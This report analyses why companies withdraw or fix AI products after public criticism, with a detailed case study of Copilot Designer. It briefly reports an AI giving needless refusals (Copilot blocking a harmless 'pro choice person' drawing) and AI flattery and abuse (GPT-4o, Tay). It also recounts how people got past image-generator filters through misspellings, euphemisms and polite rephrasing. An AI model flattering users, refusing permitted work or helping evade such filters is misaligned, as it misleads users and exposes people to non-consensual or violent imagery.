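- Outside tests often led to abandonment, but outsiders could run them only if they had access to the system.
- Press coverage or a viral post was often a turning point.
- New laws banning a type of system worked faster than court cases under existing law.
- Public notice before launch sometimes let critics stop a system before it harmed anyone.
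- A clearly stated purpose, such as raising rents, gave critics something specific to campaign against.

Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the tool. Zoom didn't respond to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one person's tweet went viral. Campaigners who had to go to court waited much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they got a settlement.

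The 24 out of 40 is not an abandonment rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation. That left few obscure cases for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much visibility matters. They also counted a system as abandoned if a single customer dropped it. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, but its maker renamed itself a month later and stayed in business.

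The reasons are also uncertain, because few organisations explained their decisions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some acted because of shareholders or financial forecasts that never appeared in the public record.

They warn that their account may not fit recent generative systems. One likely reason is that the company behind a chatbot can change it in an afternoon, so it has many options between keeping the product as it is and abandoning it. Another is that nearly all the products in this report are consumer products, so being one can't explain why Google paused Gemini's pictures of people but kept AI Overviews. Dependence on other systems explains that difference better, since AI Overviews is part of Google's main search page. But New York kept MyCity online for 22 months, even though it was a stand-alone chatbot that anyone could test and it got plenty of bad press.

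### Who suffers the harm and who pays for it

Richards and colleagues found no sign in the AI Incident Database that a response is more likely when everybody knows which company is responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents where one organisation did both therefore had a response about 3.7% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. With so few responses, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

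Their finding is good evidence that knowing who is responsible doesn't guarantee accountability, but weak evidence about product changes, because most of the tagged reports described what parents, legislators and other outsiders did. Anonymous deepfakes drew many such reactions, perhaps because the victims had no company to complain to.

Richards and colleagues also tentatively suggest that organisations get more substantive responses than individual users do. Their main example is Microsoft, which published a blog post after Tay abused people on Twitter, but opened an official investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation in a later incident. However, Microsoft also took Tay offline within a day, which weakens the contrast because it probably did more for users than an investigation would have.

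The cases in this report don't settle whether companies respond more readily to organisations than to individuals. The BBC has lawyers and an audience of millions, yet Apple took at least 33 days to suspend its news summaries. Sharon Maxwell, an individual posting on Instagram, got Tessa withdrawn in about a day. But a talent agency and an actors' union were among the loudest critics of Muse Image, and Meta removed the disputed function within three days. Organisations may have an advantage mainly because they can keep complaining after an individual would have given up.

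Allmendinger and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that a harm matters to a company once it threatens to cost the company money. In their data, companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can sue or complain to a regulator, but no particular person can sue over worse public debate. Fraud also fits this explanation. Victims of deepfake adverts on Facebook lose the money, while the law largely shields the platform, and companies' filings omitted the risk type in 42% of fraud cases.

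One product example from Allmendinger and colleagues is Meta, which stopped using face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case. But they measured what companies told investors, and they acknowledge that they did not observe costs. The cost explanation is also hard to disprove. If embarrassment counts as a cost, almost any response fits the explanation, including Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat.

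### Six factors and the cases

The table tests six possible predictors on the cases in the earlier sections.

| Factor | Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of the fix | A company acts sooner if it can switch something off or restore an old version | Bing Chat; Gemini images; GPT-4o's flattery; Grok's edited system prompt | MyCity, which New York could have switched off at any time; Grok's image editing |
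| Commercial value of the feature | A company protects a feature that brings in money or users | AI Overviews; Grok's images, which X first limited to paying users; Tessa, which earned little and went quickly | MyCity, which stayed although it earned nothing; Apple's news summaries, a minor feature with a slow response |
| Identifiable victims | A named victim leads to a stronger response | Character.AI after Sewell Setzer's death; ChatGPT's parental controls after Adam Raine's | Bing Chat and Gemini images, which changed in days without one; Grok's images, which had many victims and a slower response |
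| Evidence of company knowledge | Proof that staff knew leads to a stronger response | Meta's internal chatbot rules, published in August 2025 | Meta's chatbots in April 2025, when reports of staff warnings led to no major change for months |
| Legal threat | Lawsuits and regulators lead to larger changes | Character.AI's ban for under-18s; Grok's images; Meta's pause on characters for teenagers | Muse Image and Gemini images, which changed before any known case; AI Overviews, which Google kept after a German court held it liable |
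| Supplier or store able to act | An outside company with less to lose steps in | Talkie on Apple's store; Kumma; the Luocute bunny on Amazon | MyCity, which Microsoft went on supporting; Talkie on Google Play |

None of the six factors fits every case. The ease of fixing a problem seems to be the best predictor of how quickly a company responds, and commercial value is a fairly good predictor of how much it gives up. For example, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, but at first it removed AI Overviews from only two searches about liver tests.

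Legal threats are associated with large, late changes. The comparison itself partly produces this pattern, because a lawsuit takes months to become dangerous and people have less reason to sue a company that fixed its product quickly.

MyCity fails three of the six tests. The city could easily have ended it without losing revenue, and it had a supplier that could have stepped in. The table leaves out some differences between a public body and a company. New York would not lose customers to a rival city's chatbot, and a landlord who broke the law on its advice would probably face the consequences alone. The main drawback of withdrawing the bot was political, since Mayor Adams would have had to admit that the project had failed, while Mayor Mamdani could blame somebody else for the failure.

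The table has a more basic weakness. Hindsight affects the scoring, because a fix looks easy once a company has made it. The factors also tend to occur together. Character.AI, for example, had named victims, several lawsuits and few users under 18 to lose. With six factors and about 15 cases, one can explain almost any outcome after the fact, so the table is better for ruling out simple rules than for predicting the next case.

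### Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer helps show the effect of publicity because Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported much the same faults twice, first inside the company and then in public. The tool generates images from text prompts using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones did not work on it and tested it in his own time.

Outsiders had already struggled to get Microsoft's attention. The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) reports that Josh McDuffie, a Canadian user, found in October 2023 that Image Creator, a Microsoft tool running on the same model, would make violent pictures of politicians and members of minorities. He submitted the prompt to a Microsoft programme that pays people for finding faults. Microsoft rejected it twice because it didn't count as a security vulnerability. The Post's columnist tried the same programme and then a feedback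 form, also without success.

Microsoft promised improvements only after the columnist called its head of communications. By the time the column came out in late December, McDuffie's exact prompt no longer worked, but a version with a few words changed still did.

According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3*, Jones began his own reports on 1 December by telling his managers that he had found a way round some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They sent him to Microsoft's internal security system. Staff there closed the case the same day because it didn't threaten the company's own network or accounts, and suggested that he tell OpenAI. He did so on 9 December and got no reply.

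On 14 December, Jones published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He writes in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a set of his letters, that he deleted the post after Microsoft's legal department, through his manager, demanded it.

Microsoft and OpenAI later said they had investigated the vulnerability he reported in December and that his technique did not get past their filters. His February complaint was a separate matter because it concerned prompts that were ordinary phrases anyone could type.

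In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to online groups that used Microsoft's Designer tool. Microsoft tightened the tool within days, and SiliconANGLE (2024) covered the change on 29 January. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*, users could no longer bypass the filters by misspelling a celebrity's name or by describing a sexual picture without sexual words. One critic objected that less famous people might still have no protection.

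Jones tried again internally on 14 February, in a post that colleagues viewed more than 70,000 times. He asked Microsoft to take Copilot Designer off the market until it was safe, and gave examples:

- The prompt "car accident" had produced a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car.
- The prompt "pro choice" routinely produced alarming pictures.
- A prompt about teenagers playing assassins produced endless pictures of children with realistic assault rifles. He had reported this one before.

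On 6 March he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to the head of the Federal Trade Commission. He posted the letter to the agency on LinkedIn, according to WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive*. He wrote that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool, add warnings about its content or change its Android rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, says the television channel CNBC reported on the letters first.

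Two days later, several of the prompts no longer worked. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) cites CNBC's finding that Copilot now refused "pro choice", "pro life", "four twenty" (slang for cannabis) and the request for teenagers with rifles. Copilot also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft said only that it was continuously monitoring and adjusting the tool.

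Most of the changes fixed individual queries, as Google's first removals of liver-test summaries did. CNBC could still get bloody car crashes and pictures that seemed to infringe Disney's copyright, and "automobile accident" still produced women in lacy clothing. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* found that the tool refused "automobile accident" but accepted the same request phrased as a polite question, though none of the resulting pictures showed women in lacy clothing. The tool also refused a harmless request to draw "a pro choice person".

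### Whether publicity caused the change

Microsoft's staff could read about "pro choice" and the rifle pictures on 14 February, 21 days before the public letters. The Decoder's first article, dated 7 March, reported that Jones's prompts still worked despite his warnings, so Microsoft had not fixed them in the meantime. The letters contained little that was new to Microsoft, but they informed people outside the company.

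Technical difficulty doesn't explain the delay very well either. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT, which used the same image model, already had safeguards that dealt with many of the problems. Microsoft had also behaved much the same way twice before. In autumn 2023 it ignored or rejected reports sent through its forms, then acted after a journalist called. It later tightened Designer within days of the Taylor Swift story.

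So publicity, whether through the letters or the news coverage of them, probably caused at least the timing of the March changes. The letters went to a regulator and to Microsoft's board on the day the press reported them, and either letter could have frightened managers more than the coverage did. The agency confirmed that it had received its letter but declined to say more, so nobody outside knows whether it contacted Microsoft. The timing may also be a coincidence, if Microsoft ordinarily takes about three weeks to approve a new filter.

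Publicity had much less influence on what Microsoft changed. Jones's letter to the agency used "car accident" as its leading example, yet Microsoft blocked less prominent examples and the problem with crash pictures remained. Blocking "pro choice" takes one entry in a list of forbidden phrases. But a car crash is an ordinary subject and the model added the women unprompted, so a word filter would either miss the problem or block many innocent pictures. To fix the problem, Microsoft would have had to check the finished images more carefully or change the model. By 8 March it had also not met Jones's main request, which was to withdraw the tool.

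### Other explanations

A company may respond to bad publicity by announcing a change it was already working on. Character.AI had spent a month on its model for teenagers before the Texas families sued, and OpenAI had consulted physicians about distressed users before the Raine case became public. But earlier plans can't easily explain the fastest reversals. Meta launched the Instagram function in Muse Image on 7 July and removed it on 10 July. It is very unlikely to have planned the removal before the launch, so the public reaction is by far the most likely cause.

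The effects of litigation are harder to separate from those of publicity, because the public often learns of a failure from a court filing. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and the New York Times's account of it came a day apart, too close together to separate their effects by date. The later stages of a lawsuit are easier to distinguish, because a trial date or a demand for documents puts pressure on a company long after most readers have forgotten the story. This may be why Meta paused teenagers' access to its characters a week before the New Mexico trial, five months after Reuters published the rulebook.

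Publicity may also have contributed indirectly to the restrictions on Grok, even if regulatory pressure was the direct cause, because press reports had prompted Ofcom to contact X. The press seems to have had a similar indirect effect in Oregon. Senator Ron Wyden contacted the state's human services department immediately after the Associated Press story, and the department made its decision within two weeks.

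Relying on famous cases biases the whole argument, because a reversal makes a second news story and people are more likely to remember a failure that ended in one. Suppose the press exposes 200 failures and companies withdraw the product after 40 of them, or 20%. If 36 of those withdrawals become well known, but only 40 of the other 160 cases do, then 36 of the 76 famous cases, or 47%, ended in a withdrawal. Anyone who studied only the famous cases would think companies withdraw products after exposure more than twice as often as they do. The database counts avoid some of this bias, although they too depend on the press noticing the outcome.

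Famous cases also leave out the most important comparison, with faults nobody publicised. Companies fix many of these without being asked. If they fix unpublicised faults as often as publicised ones, publicity makes no difference to whether a fault is fixed.

A better test of publicity would start with 40 similar faults in a chatbot. Researchers would report all of them to the company privately, publish 20 chosen at random, and check all 40 a month later. If the company had fixed 15 of the published faults and five of the others, publicity would be the obvious explanation. The researchers would have to leave out any fault dangerous enough that users need an immediate warning, and the company would have to treat the private reports as it normally does. Gender Shades and its re-test came closest to this design, but without the random selection.

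Publicity may often prompt a response, but the form of that response depends heavily on the company, even when the criticism is similar. IBM and Microsoft responded to Gender Shades by improving their software, while Amazon, which did badly in the re-test, argued that the researchers had not used its product properly.

### When withdrawal does harm

Publicity can make companies act badly as well as quickly. Johnson and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which losing one system disrupts others that rely on it. After courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much care disabled people would get, officials had to scramble to create a new process, for instance by training human assessors, but people who need help getting out of bed can't wait for one.

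Generative products can cause smaller versions of the same problem. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users built their own copies, which lacked ChatGPT's safeguards. Copilot's refusal to draw "a pro choice person" protected nobody. NEDA withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, just as it was about to close its helpline, so some people may have lost both at once.

These are good reasons to plan a withdrawal, but they don't justify leaving a harmful product running. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations limit how much depends on an algorithm and budget for a replacement before they need one. A company can also restrict only the part that failed, as Google did when it stopped Gemini from drawing people but let it keep drawing landscapes. Many products also have an adequate fallback. Without MyCity, a shop owner in New York could still have read the city's web pages.

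Tessa is the hardest case for this reply. Ideally, NEDA would have switched off the generative answers and kept the scripted lessons. But NEDA said it didn't know about the generative feature. If so, it couldn't have known which part to switch off, and it was reasonable to stop the whole bot for a few days while Cass found the fault. The stronger criticism is that the withdrawal became permanent, so users lost the scripted lessons, which researchers had tested, along with the untested generative answers.
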